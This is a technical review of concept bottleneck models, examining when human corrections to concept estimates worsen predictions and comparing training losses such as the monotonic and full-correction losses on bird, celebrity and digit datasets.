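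Tarek and colleagues trained their model on corrections by replacing its estimates with true measurements at random, with a probability that rose from 0.3 to 0.8, and penalising differences between the predictions with and without the replacements. They scored it by macro-F1, which gives each of the four response categories equal weight. The score was 0.481 without corrections and 0.482 after one random correction, but fell to 0.437 after two and 0.392 after six. They attribute the fall to partial corrections that left the volumes, percentage changes and threshold flags inconsistent with each other. The dataset has only 361 pairs of scans, and the size of the fall varied widely between the five parts of the data used for testing. Still, the result shows that partial corrections can make predictions worse even when a model is trained with random replacements.

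The problem is older than modern CBMs. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes "non-monotonic error" in an image-captioning system with several components, where improving one component's output did not always improve the caption.

### Why sufficiency and localisation do not prevent harm

Verghese and colleagues' proof that harm can be arbitrarily large, even when localisation holds exactly and Espinosa Zarlenga's other condition, sufficiency, almost holds, constructs a small model:

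- C is a known concept, and U is a factor missing from the concept list. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other.
- The encoder's estimate Ĉ is also 0 or 1, and is wrong with probability p.
- The label is Y = C + bU, where b is a number greater than 1.
- The residual unit holds Z = Ĉ ⊕ U. The symbol ⊕ gives 0 if the two values are equal and 1 if they differ.
- The label predictor receives a concept value c and a residual value z, and outputs c + b(c ⊕ z).

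The residual unit Z encodes U, using the encoder's own estimate Ĉ as the key. Without corrections, the label predictor recovers the missing factor U exactly by computing Ĉ ⊕ Z. Its only mistakes come from errors in Ĉ, and its average squared loss is p.

A correction changes the key but leaves the code as it was. Take b = 10, with C = 1 and U = 0, so that the true label is 1. The encoder wrongly estimates 0 for the concept:

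| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Concept value c | 0 | 1 |
| Residual value z | 0 | 0 |
| Recovered U, c ⊕ z | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 11 |
| Squared error | 1 | 100 |

When the estimate is wrong, correcting it makes the label predictor recover the opposite of U. The average loss rises from p to b²p, so the harm is (b² − 1)p, which grows without limit as b increases.

Localisation nevertheless holds exactly. The label takes four different values, one for each combination of C and U, so the true concept provides log 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about it. The estimate Ĉ provides exactly as much once Z is known. Sufficiency falls short by

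−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is 0.056 nats when p is 0.01, compared with the 0.69 nats that the residual unit would need to supply. The shortfall approaches zero as p does.

The proof makes the harm "arbitrarily large" by stretching the scale of the label. But the harm is always less than 4p times the label's variance, which is (b² + 1)/4. With p = 0.01, it is below 4% of the variance, however large b is. However, all of the harm falls on the images where the concept was wrong, which are the ones that most need correcting. On those images, the squared error grows by a factor of b².

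The theorem also does not show that training with the full-correction loss would produce such a model. The example has only one known concept, so correcting it is a full correction, and the full-correction loss would penalise the error that follows. If the residual unit stored U directly, a label predictor that output c + bz would have the same loss of p before the correction and zero loss after it. But with many concepts, the same failure can occur when only some of them have been corrected, and the full-correction loss does not apply there.

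### The monotonic loss

Verghese and colleagues therefore penalise every correction that makes the label loss worse. Let ℓ(S) be the label loss on one image after corrections to the set S, and let i be a concept outside S. The penalty for correcting i next is

max(0, ℓ(S with i added) − ℓ(S))

The monotonic loss, L_mono, averages this over images and over possible next corrections. If it were zero for every such step, no correction could raise the loss, in any order, so there would be no partial or full harm. The complete objective is

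label loss + λ × concept loss + λ_int × L_int + λ_mono × L_mono

Suppose that a person corrects three concepts on one image, and the label loss goes from 0.9 to 1.1, then to 0.6 and finally to 0.3:

| Concepts corrected | Label loss | Change from previous state | Change from start | Monotonic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | | | |
| 1 | 1.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
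| 3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0 |

The full-correction loss is 0.3, the same as if the loss had fallen steadily from 0.9. The monotonic loss is the average of 0.2, 0 and 0, or 0.067. Later improvements do not offset the first rise, so the monotonic loss still penalizes the worse prediction that someone would get by stopping after one correction.

The penalty is stricter than the definition of harm. If the losses along a path are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3, the second correction adds a penalty of 0.1, even though the loss never rises above its starting value. The penalty also applies to each image separately, so a fall in loss on one image cannot offset a rise on another.

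A label predictor that ignored the concepts completely would have a monotonic loss of zero, because corrections would change nothing. Training can also remove a rise in loss after a correction by making the prediction before it worse instead of making the one after it better. The ordinary label loss and the full-correction loss discourage both, so L_mono should be used alongside them rather than in place of them. If partial corrections stop making predictions worse but the intervention curve becomes flat or uncorrected accuracy falls, λ_mono is probably too high.

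### Sampling the steps

With k concepts, there are k × 2ᵏ⁻¹ possible steps from one set of corrections to the next. That is 80 for five concepts, but about 3 × 10¹⁶ for 50, so training has to sample them:

1. Draw the number of concepts already corrected, with every whole number from 0 to k − 1 equally likely.
2. Put the concepts in a random order.
3. Correct that many concepts from the start of the order, and compute the label loss.
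4. Correct the next concept too, and compute the label loss again.
5. Record the size of any rise.

Verghese and colleagues sampled five steps for each batch of training images. In their synthetic tests, sampling more than five brought little further benefit. Each step requires two runs of the label predictor.

Sampling the number of corrections uniformly trains the model equally on early and late corrections, which may not suit a model whose users make only a few. With 50 concepts, only 10% of the sampled steps are among the first five corrections. On the CUB training set that Verghese and colleagues used, the longest possible training run would sample about 450 first corrections, or nine for each concept. It would also sample about 450 second corrections, though 2,450 are possible. This sparse coverage matters less for a linear label predictor such as theirs. Builders could reasonably sample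 early steps more often if their label predictor is deeper or their users rarely correct more than three concepts.

### Why gradients stop at the concept estimates

If correcting a concept raises the loss from 0.9 to 1.1, training could remove the penalty by changing the encoder's concept estimate so that the loss before the correction is also 1.1. The correction would then no longer raise the loss, but the concept estimate might be worse. Verghese and colleagues prevent this with a stop-gradient, which treats the concept estimates as constants when computing the gradients of L_mono. The penalty can still change the label predictor and the residual units. In the synthetic study, concept error rose significantly without the stop-gradient and rose less with it.

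### The synthetic study

The synthetic data had five known concepts and two to 15 hidden ones, all with continuous values. The yes-or-no label depended on a weighted sum of both kinds, plus noise. Verghese and colleagues trained 10,500 Hybrid CBMs, varying the weight of the hidden concepts and the weights of the two losses. With only five concepts to correct, they could test all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders of making them.

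Without either loss, both full and partial harm were positive, and 84% of the correction orders passed through a harmful state. These models were entirely linear, so the problem does not require a complicated network. The full-correction loss made full harm negative, so correcting all five concepts helped, but partial harm remained. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. The monotonic loss alone was less effective against full harm. At moderate weights, the two losses changed label accuracy by at most 0.043 percentage points.

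In these data, harm was more common when the concept list was less complete, meaning that the label depended more on hidden concepts. Full harm was also larger, but the largest partial harm did not grow.

### The CUB study

For the test on real photographs, Verghese and colleagues drew their 80 sets of 50 concepts from the 312 CUB attributes, using crowdworkers' labels for each image without the majority vote. They weighted some sets towards attributes that help identify the species and others towards less useful ones.

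They measured how incomplete each set was by training a linear classifier to predict species from the set's true concept values. They divided the classifier's validation loss by that of a classifier that used only how common each species was. A score of 0 would mean that the concepts fully determine the species, and a score of 1 that they don't help predict it. The 80 sets scored between 0.60 and 0.86, so all were far from complete.

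For each set, they trained three Hybrid CBMs with 32 residual units on top of a fixed image network. One used neither loss, one used the full-correction loss with a weight of 1, and one used that loss plus the monotonic loss with a weight of 100. They then corrected the concepts of every model in the same 512 random orders. Maximum partial harm is the largest harm at any intermediate point in those orders, and the table gives its average over the 80 concept sets:

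| | Full-correction loss | Both losses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean maximum partial harm | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders with a harmful state (%) | 91.2 | 51.4 |
| Uncorrected accuracy (%) | 78.21 | 78.11 |
| Squared error of concept estimates | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

The monotonic loss reduced maximum partial harm by about 93% and uncorrected accuracy by 0.10 percentage points. Accuracy was still slightly above the 77.94% of models trained with neither loss. As in the synthetic study, less complete sets had more harmful orders and greater full harm. On CUB, they also had greater maximum partial harm.

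The concept error is harder to explain. It was 0.1410 with neither loss, so adding the monotonic loss undid about two thirds of the increase that came with the full-correction loss. Neither loss can train the concept estimates directly, because the full-correction loss overwrites all of them and the stop-gradient blocks the monotonic loss. Both losses probably affect concept error indirectly, by changing the label predictor through which the ordinary label loss trains the encoder. Concept error is therefore worth checking even with the stop-gradient.

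### How serious is the remaining harm?

After training with both losses, just over half of the orders still contained a harmful state. This figure overstates the problem, because Verghese and colleagues counted an order as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 10⁻⁸ at any of its 49 intermediate states. A rise that small has no practical importance, and the mean maximum rise of 0.0004 indicates that most of the remaining rises were tiny.

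The harm before adding the monotonic loss was also small on average. A rise of 0.0054 in average loss is equivalent to lowering the probability of the right species from 0.800 to 0.796 on every photograph. But the same rise could come from a drop from 0.80 to 0.47 on one photograph in a hundred. The second case would matter much more for a medical model, so it is worth counting how many individual predictions go from right to wrong after one, two or three corrections.

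The reported maximum covers only the sampled orders, so an untested combination could be worse. Random orders also select wrong and right concept values at the same rate, whereas participants in the bird study by Bogani and colleagues changed 33% of the wrong values but only 5% of the right ones. A validation test would be closer to actual use if it changed only wrong values, in the order users or a policy would choose them.

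Some of the tested states are also implausible, because the random orders correct single attributes even where a person would correct a whole group at once. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that such states may account for some of the harm from partial corrections, and suggest sampling plausible states more often. Where concepts come in groups, sampling whole groups would be a simple start.

The CUB study did not include RandInt or IntCEM, which also train on partly corrected concepts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires penalizing rises in the loss and how much would come from any training on partial corrections. The brain-tumour model's results suggest that random replacement is not always enough, but that model differs from a Hybrid CBM in too many ways to settle the question.

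### Updating the concepts that nobody corrected

Another approach changes the other concepts after each correction to avoid inconsistent states. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds a small model that takes the current concept values and a record of which ones a person has supplied, and predicts new values for the rest. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead computes the joint probability of the label and the remaining concepts, given the corrected ones.

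Either method could help when errors cancel each other out. If two concepts usually occur together, confirming that the first is present raises the estimate for the second, so one correction may fix both. The benefit depends on how well the model has learned these relationships. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* also passes corrections on to other concepts, and its concept accuracy on the AwA2 animal photographs fell slightly after the first corrections and then recovered.

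In the harm theorem's model, the harm comes from a residual unit that still depends on the old estimate. Updating other concepts would not fix this, because the model has no others, so either the unit or the way the label predictor uses it has to change.

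## Adapting the training to scalar, probabilistic and residual models

RandInt and IntCEM rely on the fact that a correction in a concept embedding model (CEM) selects a learned vector, which the label loss can still improve. Many CBMs have no such vectors. Some pass a single number per concept to the label predictor, some treat the concepts as random variables that depend on one another, and some add a residual channel that corrections leave unchanged. All of these models can be trained on corrections, but the training affects different parts of each, and a loss that works well in one can achieve little in another.

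### IntCEM's losses on ordinary CBMs

IntCEM's losses require only that the training code can correct a concept, so they also apply to a CBM that passes one number per concept. In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained joint CBMs with the rollout loss added, and with the label loss computed at the start and end of the correction sequence, and tested the resulting models on incomplete CUB.

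With probabilities, the losses did not improve the model at any number of corrections and could make it worse. With logits, the model outperformed an ordinary logit CBM only after many corrections. Its accuracy varied widely between runs, especially after few corrections, and with few or no corrections it was far below IntCEM's. Ordinary joint logit CBMs were already unstable on this task, so the added losses may not have caused all of the variation.

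Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest two reasons. A single number gives the label predictor less information than a vector, and overwriting that number with a constant blocks the gradient from the label loss to the encoder, as RandInt also does in scalar models.

The blockage grows with each correction in a sequence. Incomplete CUB has seven concept groups. At IntCEM's usual settings, and assuming that the policy never picks a group twice, only about two groups on average still have the encoder's estimates at the end of a sequence. In about 29% of sequences, no group does, so the loss at the end cannot train the encoder.

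### Why the full-correction loss did better

Blocked gradients cannot fully explain the poor results. The full-correction loss passes no gradient to the encoder in a scalar model, yet joint logit models became receptive to corrections when Espinosa Zarlenga trained them with this loss in 2026.

The two experiments used the same bird task and a linear label predictor, but they differed in several other ways:

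| | IntCEM's losses, 2023 | Full-correction loss, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups corrected in training | A quarter on average, then up to six more | All seven |
| Weight of the loss after corrections, relative to the other label loss | 1.1 to 1.8 | 10 |
| Corrections already made for the other label loss | A quarter of the groups on average | None |
| Logits for "present" and "absent" | 95th and 5th percentiles | +5 and −5 |
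| Policy network and rollout loss | Yes | No |
| Image network | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 |

No published experiment changes these settings one at a time, so the cause is uncertain. The weight on errors after corrections is an obvious candidate. In the 2023 trial, such an error counted less than twice as much as an error at the start of the sequence. In 2026, it counted ten times as much as an error with no corrections.

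The percentiles may also have weakened the corrections. The value for "present" is the 95th percentile, so 5% of the training photographs have a logit above it. Suppose that a concept is present in 10% of photographs and that the encoder gives all of them higher logits than the rest. Half of the photographs that show the concept then have logits above the value for "present", so confirming the concept *lowers* its logit in those photographs. If the concept is present in only 5%, the value for "present" is close to the lowest logit of any photograph that shows it. CUB can contain concepts this rare, because the selection rule required them to be present in only ten of the 200 species. A fixed value of +5 avoids this problem unless the encoder's logit is already higher.

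The 2023 trial may also have had little room for improvement. In the same paper, an independent CBM reached 69.54% with all 22 concepts corrected, while an ordinary joint logit CBM averaged 68.42% with none corrected. If 69.54% was close to the limit for a scalar model in that set-up, no loss function could have produced a steep intervention curve. However, *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 84.91% for a linear classifier trained on the true values of a 22-concept set built in the same way. The 2023 training recipe may therefore have kept the label predictor from learning all it could from the concepts.

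Probabilities have a further disadvantage with a linear label predictor, which multiplies each concept's value by a weight. When a correction sets an absent concept to 0, the concept adds nothing to the score and its weight gets no gradient from that example. A logit model represents an absent concept as a negative number, which still trains the weight. Koh and colleagues also suspected that the sigmoid makes optimisation harder by squashing the concept scores. Despite these disadvantages, the full-correction loss also made joint CBMs that use probabilities more receptive to corrections on incomplete CUB.

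For a scalar model, a heavily weighted full-correction loss is therefore a better starting point than IntCEM's losses, and it needs no policy network. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) uses a related loss to fine-tune ordinary networks. The loss trains them to predict the right label after someone edits an internal layer to match the true concepts.

### How one correction can update other concepts

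If a person confirms that a bird is mainly yellow, a yellow crown also becomes more likely, but an ordinary CBM leaves its estimate for the crown unchanged. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) replaced the separate concept estimates with a joint normal distribution over all the concept logits. The network outputs a mean for each logit, and a covariance matrix describes how the logits vary together. The matrix can differ from image to image or be the same for all images.

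When a person corrects concept i, the mean logit of another concept j changes by

(covariance of i and j / variance of i) × (corrected logit of i − old mean of i)

Suppose the logit for "mainly yellow" has a mean of −1 and a variance of 4, the logit for "yellow crown" has a mean of −0.5, and their covariance is 2. Correcting the "mainly yellow" logit to +3 raises it by 4, so the mean logit for "yellow crown" rises by 2/4 × 4 = 2, to 1.5. This raises the probability of "yellow crown" from 0.38 to 0.82. With several corrections at once, the same rule uses blocks of the covariance matrix instead of single numbers.

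The value used for "present" matters even more here than in an ordinary CBM. If the mean for "mainly yellow" had been +4, the same correction would have lowered it by 1 and the crown's logit by 0.5, even though the person agreed with the model. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore choose corrected logits that always move towards the person's answer but stay within the range that the model's distribution makes plausible.

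The label predictor receives zeros and ones drawn from the distribution, not the logits, and the model averages its predictions over many draws. A person's corrections are also zeros and ones, so even a stochastic CBM trained without corrections avoids the mismatch of scales that can harm an ordinary joint CBM. Training with corrections can still help it learn how far a change in one concept should move the others.

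### Training the covariance on random corrections

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* tests this on an already trained CBM. The method freezes the CBM, uses its concept logits as the means, and trains only a small added module that supplies the covariances. A hospital with an approved model, for example, could switch off the module and recover the original predictions exactly.

For each training photograph, the version with corrections works as follows:

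1. The frozen CBM outputs the mean logits, and the new module supplies the covariance matrix.
2. The code picks 20% of the concepts at random, or about 22 of the 112 on complete CUB.
3. It sets their logits to values that correspond to probabilities very close to 1 or 0, depending on the true values.
4. It updates the means and covariances of all the other concepts.
5. It draws logits from the updated distribution, converts them to probabilities, and draws many lists of zeros and ones.
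6. The label predictor runs on each list, and the code averages the predictions.
7. The code computes the concept and label losses from the results.

Steps 2 to 7 run 20 times for each photograph in every pass through the data, with a new random choice of concepts each time. The code updates the covariance module using the average of the 20 losses. More than 20 repetitions brought no further benefit.

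Without corrections, the covariances affect the loss only through the random draws. When a concept is corrected during training, they also determine how far the other concepts move, so a poor update raises the loss directly.

The table compares the models on complete CUB, using one covariance matrix for all photographs. The area under the intervention curve is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Uncorrected accuracy (%) | Area, least certain first | Area, random order | Training time (minutes) |
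|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 67.40 | 0.9551 | 0.8927 | 120 |
| Stochastic CBM, trained from scratch | 65.52 | 0.9671 | 0.9085 | 136 |
| Post-hoc, trained without corrections | 68.40 | 0.9680 | 0.9081 | 12 |
| Post-hoc, trained with corrections | 68.20 | 0.9704 | 0.8846 | 235 |

When the least certain concepts were corrected first, adding the covariance module raised the area by 0.0129, and training it on corrections added another 0.0024. Most of the benefit therefore came from letting corrections affect other concepts, which took 12 minutes of training. Training on corrections took about 19 times as long, almost twice the time needed to train the original CBM.

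When concepts were corrected in random order, training on corrections made the result worse, dropping the model below even the plain CBM. This is surprising, because the corrections used in training were random too. The paper also describes the plotted curves as showing both post-hoc versions above the plain CBM in label accuracy, which conflicts with these areas, so the result needs checking. If it is right, one possible cause is that the module always trained with about 22 concepts corrected at once, never with two or 80. Varying that number, which the paper leaves to future work, would be a sensible first change.

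The model trained on corrections was also much more sensitive to the values that represent a person's answers. Its training used probabilities close to 0 and 1. When the test instead used the 5th and 95th percentiles of the model's own predictions, the area fell from about 0.97 to 0.90 with the least certain concepts corrected first. The version trained without corrections lost less than 0.002. A builder who trains on corrections should therefore represent answers the same way in training and in use.

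Over the first few corrections, the post-hoc models also gained less than the stochastic CBM trained from scratch. The post-hoc version trained on corrections overtook it in label accuracy only after about 20 corrections. People often make far fewer than that, so a builder who can train the whole model may prefer to do so. The evidence comes from a single dataset with a complete concept list, and it doesn't include a full stochastic CBM trained on corrections.

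### Letting residual units respond to a correction

A stochastic CBM still predicts from its listed concepts alone, so an incomplete list limits its accuracy. Res-SCBM, the model in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, adds unlabelled residual units and includes them in the same normal distribution as the concepts, so a correction can change the residual units as well as the other concepts.

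This could prevent the kind of harm shown in Verghese and colleagues' proof, where a residual unit still depended on an estimate that a person had since corrected. In Res-SCBM, the covariance matrix differs for each image, so the model can learn which way a residual unit should move when a particular concept changes.

The training objective adds the full-correction loss to the usual losses of a stochastic CBM. At each step, the code sets every concept to its true value, updates the distribution of the residual units and samples new binary values for them. The label predictor then uses the true concepts and the new residual values. Unlike in a scalar CBM, this loss can train the encoder, because the residual values after a correction still depend on the encoder's means and covariances.

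The residual units greatly improved uncorrected accuracy on incomplete concept lists. These are the averages over three runs, in per cent, with 20 residual units and a weight of 1 on the full-correction loss:

| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic CBM | 49.03 | 68.43 |
| CEM with RandInt | 64.77 | 91.87 |
| Res-SCBM without the full-correction loss | 64.43 | 91.87 |
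| Res-SCBM with the full-correction loss | 68.20 | 91.77 |
| Linear classifier on the true concepts | 84.91 | 76.20 |

On CUB, the full-correction loss raised accuracy by almost four points even before anyone corrected a concept. It made no real difference on the animal photographs of AwA2, so builders can't count on this gain.

Res-SCBM exceeded 90% accuracy on incomplete CUB with every concept corrected. The linear classifier on the true concepts reached only 84.91%, so Res-SCBM must have combined the corrected concepts with information from its residual units. Res-SCBM was more accurate than the CEM after the first few corrections, although the CEM ended slightly higher.

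### What happens when the residual channel is large

To test whether a larger channel would crowd out the concepts, the researchers trained Res-SCBM on incomplete CUB with 20 and with 500 residual units, each with and without the full-correction loss:

| Residual units | Without the full-correction loss | With the full-correction loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Accuracy rises with corrections | Accuracy rises further |
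| 500 | Accuracy barely changes | Accuracy rises about as much as with 20 units |

Concept accuracy changed similarly in all four models as corrections accumulated. The large model without the loss therefore predicted concepts about as accurately as the others, but its label predictor made little use of them.

The flat curve also means that linking the residual units to the concepts did not keep the model receptive to corrections, possibly because the links were too weak. A residual unit and a concept can rise and fall together across photographs simply because the encoder predicts both from the image. But a correction moves the residual unit only if that photograph's covariance matrix links the two, and the training objective does not directly require such a link.

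It is unclear how much the joint distribution helps beyond the full-correction loss. Espinosa Zarlenga's Hybrid CBM, which had 500 residual units, became receptive to corrections with this loss, although corrections never changed those units. The Res-SCBM paper does not compare its model with a Hybrid CBM trained this way, or with a Res-SCBM whose residual units stay fixed during corrections. The joint distribution also takes more computation as the residual channel grows. With 22 concepts, the covariance matrix for each image has 903 distinct entries if there are 20 residual units and 136,503 if there are 500.

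*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler safeguard, switching off the entire residual channel on random training steps so that the label predictor has only the concepts to use. This is stricter than switching off individual units, because switching off 75% of a 500-unit channel still leaves about 125 units active. However, it does not train the label predictor on true concept values, so it complements the full-correction loss rather than replacing it.

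### Matching the training to the model

The table gives a first choice for each type of model, along with the result on validation data that should prompt a change:

| Model | Training to try first | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar CBM on logits | Full-correction loss with a weight of about 10 and fixed logits such as ±5 | Confirming a correct estimate makes the label less accurate |
| Scalar CBM on probabilities | The same loss, with true values of 0 and 1 | Accuracy falls as corrections accumulate, which suggests an incomplete concept list |
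| Stochastic CBM | Ordinary training first, then a trial of random corrections in varying numbers | Results get worse under a different order of corrections |
| Hybrid CBM or Res-SCBM | Full-correction loss and a small residual channel | The intervention curve is flat |

Good uncorrected accuracy and a flat intervention curve are the main sign that a model's label predictor is relying on the residual channel instead of the concepts. Concept accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, since it can be just as high as in a model that responds to corrections. A simple check is to swap the residual values between validation photographs while keeping the concepts fixed, and then to swap the concepts while keeping the residual values fixed. If only the first swap greatly reduces accuracy, the label predictor is relying on the channel. The remedy is to raise the weight of the full-correction loss or retrain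 with fewer residual units.

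## Weighing gains under correction against accuracy without it

Many of a CBM's predictions will reach users without anyone correcting a concept, so a training method that improves corrected predictions isn't worth using if it makes the others much worse. IntCEM is the best test case. The 2023 paper by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reports its accuracy with and without corrections on five tasks, alongside that of a CEM with the same architecture. Without corrections, IntCEM was almost one percentage point less accurate than the CEM on the two bird tasks and no less accurate on the other three.

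### A fair comparison

A builder can measure the cost of simulated corrections as follows:

1. Train two versions of the model that differ only in the simulated corrections. Use the same image network, concept representation, label predictor and initial weights.
2. Try equally many settings for both versions, and choose the settings and the stopping point by the same rule.
3. Repeat this with at least five random seeds, preferably ten, and compare the versions seed by seed.
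4. Measure label accuracy, label loss and concept accuracy without corrections.
5. Measure label accuracy after one, two and three corrections, and after the largest number that users are likely to make. Use the same intervention policy for both versions.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure on pictures of fictional robots, where they knew exactly how the body parts determined the label. They trained each model with ten seeds, measured its accuracy after correcting no concepts, up to one, up to three, and all of them, and ran paired significance tests.

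Their experiments suggest adding two comparisons. One is with a plain network without concepts. When the concept list left out some foot shapes, correcting every concept raised a CBM's accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7%, but a plain network reached 88% without corrections. The other is with a control in which the model's own concept estimates, rounded to 0 or 1, replace a person's answers. Rounding adds no information, so if accuracy falls, the label predictor was relying on the unrounded values. When software had chosen or labelled the concepts, this control reduced accuracy about as much as substituting the true values did.

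One of the robot experiments also shows why uncorrected accuracy is not enough to judge a model. Skirzyński and colleagues forced the label predictor to ignore whether a robot had knees, a concept that the encoder could not predict reliably. This made the model more accurate before corrections, but correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the unrestricted model, which ended up more accurate.

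The procedure should include label loss because predictions can get slightly worse with little change in accuracy. Lai and colleagues repeated Verghese and colleagues' CUB experiment with the monotonic loss. Without corrections, accuracy fell by only 0.06 points, but label loss rose in all 80 concept sets. After recalibration, the average rise was about 0.005, equivalent to lowering the probability of the right species by half a per cent of its value.

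### Scores that hide a loss at zero corrections

The area under the intervention curve is convenient for comparing models, but it gives little weight to accuracy without corrections. On CUB, the curve has 29 points, from no corrections to all 28 concept groups corrected. If each point counts equally, uncorrected accuracy gets 3.4% of the weight, while points with eight or more corrected groups get 72%. A model that lost ten percentage points of accuracy without corrections and gained one everywhere else would improve its score by 0.6 percentage points.

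Some versions of the score leave out the uncorrected model altogether. Galliamov and colleagues average accuracy from the first correction onwards. They also report the average improvement per correction, which works out as

(accuracy with all groups corrected − uncorrected accuracy) / number of groups

Making the uncorrected model worse *raises* this second score if nothing else changes.

Intervention harm has the same weakness, because it measures each model against its own uncorrected loss. Lai and colleagues separate the parts:

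loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain

Harm here is the average size of the increases in loss, and useful gain is the average size of the decreases. A model can reduce harm by responding less to every correction, but this also reduces the useful gain. In tests on three sets of breast-ultrasound images, Lai and colleagues chose between two trained models, once by lower harm and once by lower loss after correction. They gave both models the same starting prediction and corrected two groups of concepts per case. The models chosen for low harm turned fewer wrong diagnoses into right ones than the models chosen for low loss. The difference was 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points of all cases.

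A better selection rule weights each point on the curve by how often it will occur:

expected accuracy = Σₖ (share of cases with k corrections) × (accuracy after k corrections)

If 80% of cases will receive no corrections, uncorrected accuracy gets 80% of the weight. These shares may be rough guesses, but using the area under the curve also means guessing that every number of corrections is equally common.

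### IntCEM's results on five tasks

The table gives means and standard deviations over five seeds, with concept groups corrected in random order. The figures are label accuracies in per cent, except for the digit tasks, where they are AUCs.

| Task | Groups corrected | CEM with RandInt | IntCEM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | None | 79.00 ± 0.61 | 78.03 ± 0.58 | −0.97 |
| CUB | 25% | 84.08 ± 0.36 | 88.53 ± 0.23 | +4.45 |
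| Incomplete CUB | None | 75.52 ± 0.37 | 74.70 ± 0.22 | −0.82 |
| Incomplete CUB | 25% | 77.83 ± 0.33 | 78.34 ± 0.34 | +0.51 |
| CelebA | None | 31.04 ± 0.96 | 38.09 ± 0.26 | +7.05 |
| CelebA | 25% | 33.27 ± 0.94 | 42.25 ± 0.36 | +8.98 |
| Digit sums, all 12 digits as concepts | None | 90.13 ± 0.41 | 92.07 ± 0.20 | +1.94 |
| Digit sums, all 12 digits as concepts | 25% | 91.66 ± 0.41 | 93.78 ± 0.09 | +2.12 |
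| Digit sums, 8 of 12 digits as concepts | None | 86.61 ± 0.75 | 89.43 ± 0.39 | +2.82 |
| Digit sums, 8 of 12 digits as concepts | 25% | 88.22 ± 0.92 | 90.88 ± 0.25 | +2.66 |

On complete CUB, accuracy without correction falls by 0.97 points, or about 56 of the 5,794 test photographs. With five seeds and this much spread, the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 0.1 to 1.8 points, barely excluding zero. Ten seeds would narrow the interval to about 0.6 points either side. The loss on incomplete CUB is slightly smaller but more certain, with an interval of about 0.4 to 1.3 points.

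The gain after corrections to a quarter of the groups is clear on complete CUB, at 4.0 to 4.9 points, but on incomplete CUB the interval runs from almost zero to 1.0 points. These intervals cover only the variation between training runs. All the runs use the same test photographs, and a different set could shift the results further.

The comparison also falls short of the procedure above because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose IntCEM's rollout-loss weight from three values using the area under the validation curve, while the CEM had no corresponding setting to tune. Each model also stopped training based on its own validation loss, and the two losses contain different terms.

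On the bird tasks and CelebA, the version chosen by area was also the most accurate of the three without corrections. But the extra tuning mattered a great deal on CelebA, where a weight of 1 instead of 5 would have cut IntCEM's uncorrected lead over the CEM from 7.05 points to 1.85. A fairer test would have tuned the CEM over three settings too, such as three RandInt probabilities.

### How many cases must receive corrections?

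On the bird tasks, IntCEM is worth using only if enough cases receive corrections. Suppose that a share s of cases has a quarter of the concept groups corrected and the rest have none. IntCEM and the CEM have the same overall accuracy when

s × gain = (1 − s) × loss

so the break-even share is

s = loss / (loss + gain)

The break-even share is 0.97 / (0.97 + 4.45), or about 18%, on complete CUB and 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.51), or about 62%, on incomplete CUB. CelebA and the digit tasks have no break-even share because IntCEM is better both with and without corrections.

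The result depends on how many groups a person corrects and in what order:

| Groups corrected in the cases that receive help | CUB | Incomplete CUB |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, random order | 18% | 62% |
| 25%, chosen by CooP for both models | 15% | 34% |
| 50%, random order | 13% | 19% |
| 100% | 24% | 14% |

The 62% break-even share is very uncertain because the gain used to calculate it is so small. With the loss fixed at 0.82 points, varying the gain over its interval gives shares from 45% to almost 100%. Choosing the groups with CooP, the hand-designed policy, nearly halves the share. CooP's order is probably closer to real use than a random one, since people tend to correct concepts that look wrong.

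The calculation also assumes that the corrected cases are a random sample, that every correction is right, and that all label errors are equally serious. People may give more help on difficult images, where the gap between the models could be larger or smaller. The time people spend on corrections doesn't affect the comparison, because both models receive the same number of corrections.

A quarter of the groups is also a lot of help. On complete CUB, it means correcting seven groups for one photograph, and the published tables report no results between zero and seven. If accuracy rises linearly, IntCEM catches up with the CEM after about 1.25 corrected groups. After a single correction it would still be slightly behind, at 79.5% compared with 79.7%. On incomplete CUB, the same method estimates that IntCEM catches up after about 1.1 of the seven groups are corrected.

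Real users may not reach these numbers. A regression on the user studies by Bogani and colleagues suggests that a typical participant corrected at least one concept in about 12% of the trials where the model had made a concept error, and in about 3% of the trials where it had not. Without the participants who never corrected anything, the rates rise to about 35% and 10%. These tasks had only six concepts, so the rates may not carry over to a model with 28 groups. Still, they suggest that a builder should measure how often people correct the model before accepting even a one-point loss in accuracy without correction.

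### The weight on the policy's loss

The weight on IntCEM's rollout loss, λ_roll, affects accuracy even when nobody uses the policy. The table gives uncorrected label accuracy and mean concept AUC, both in per cent:

| λ_roll | CUB, label | CUB, concepts | Incomplete CUB, label | Incomplete CUB, concepts | CelebA, label | CelebA, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.79 | 93.39 | 74.66 | 94.50 | 30.66 | 85.35 |
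| 1 | 78.03 | 92.51 | 74.70 | 94.42 | 32.89 | 86.46 |
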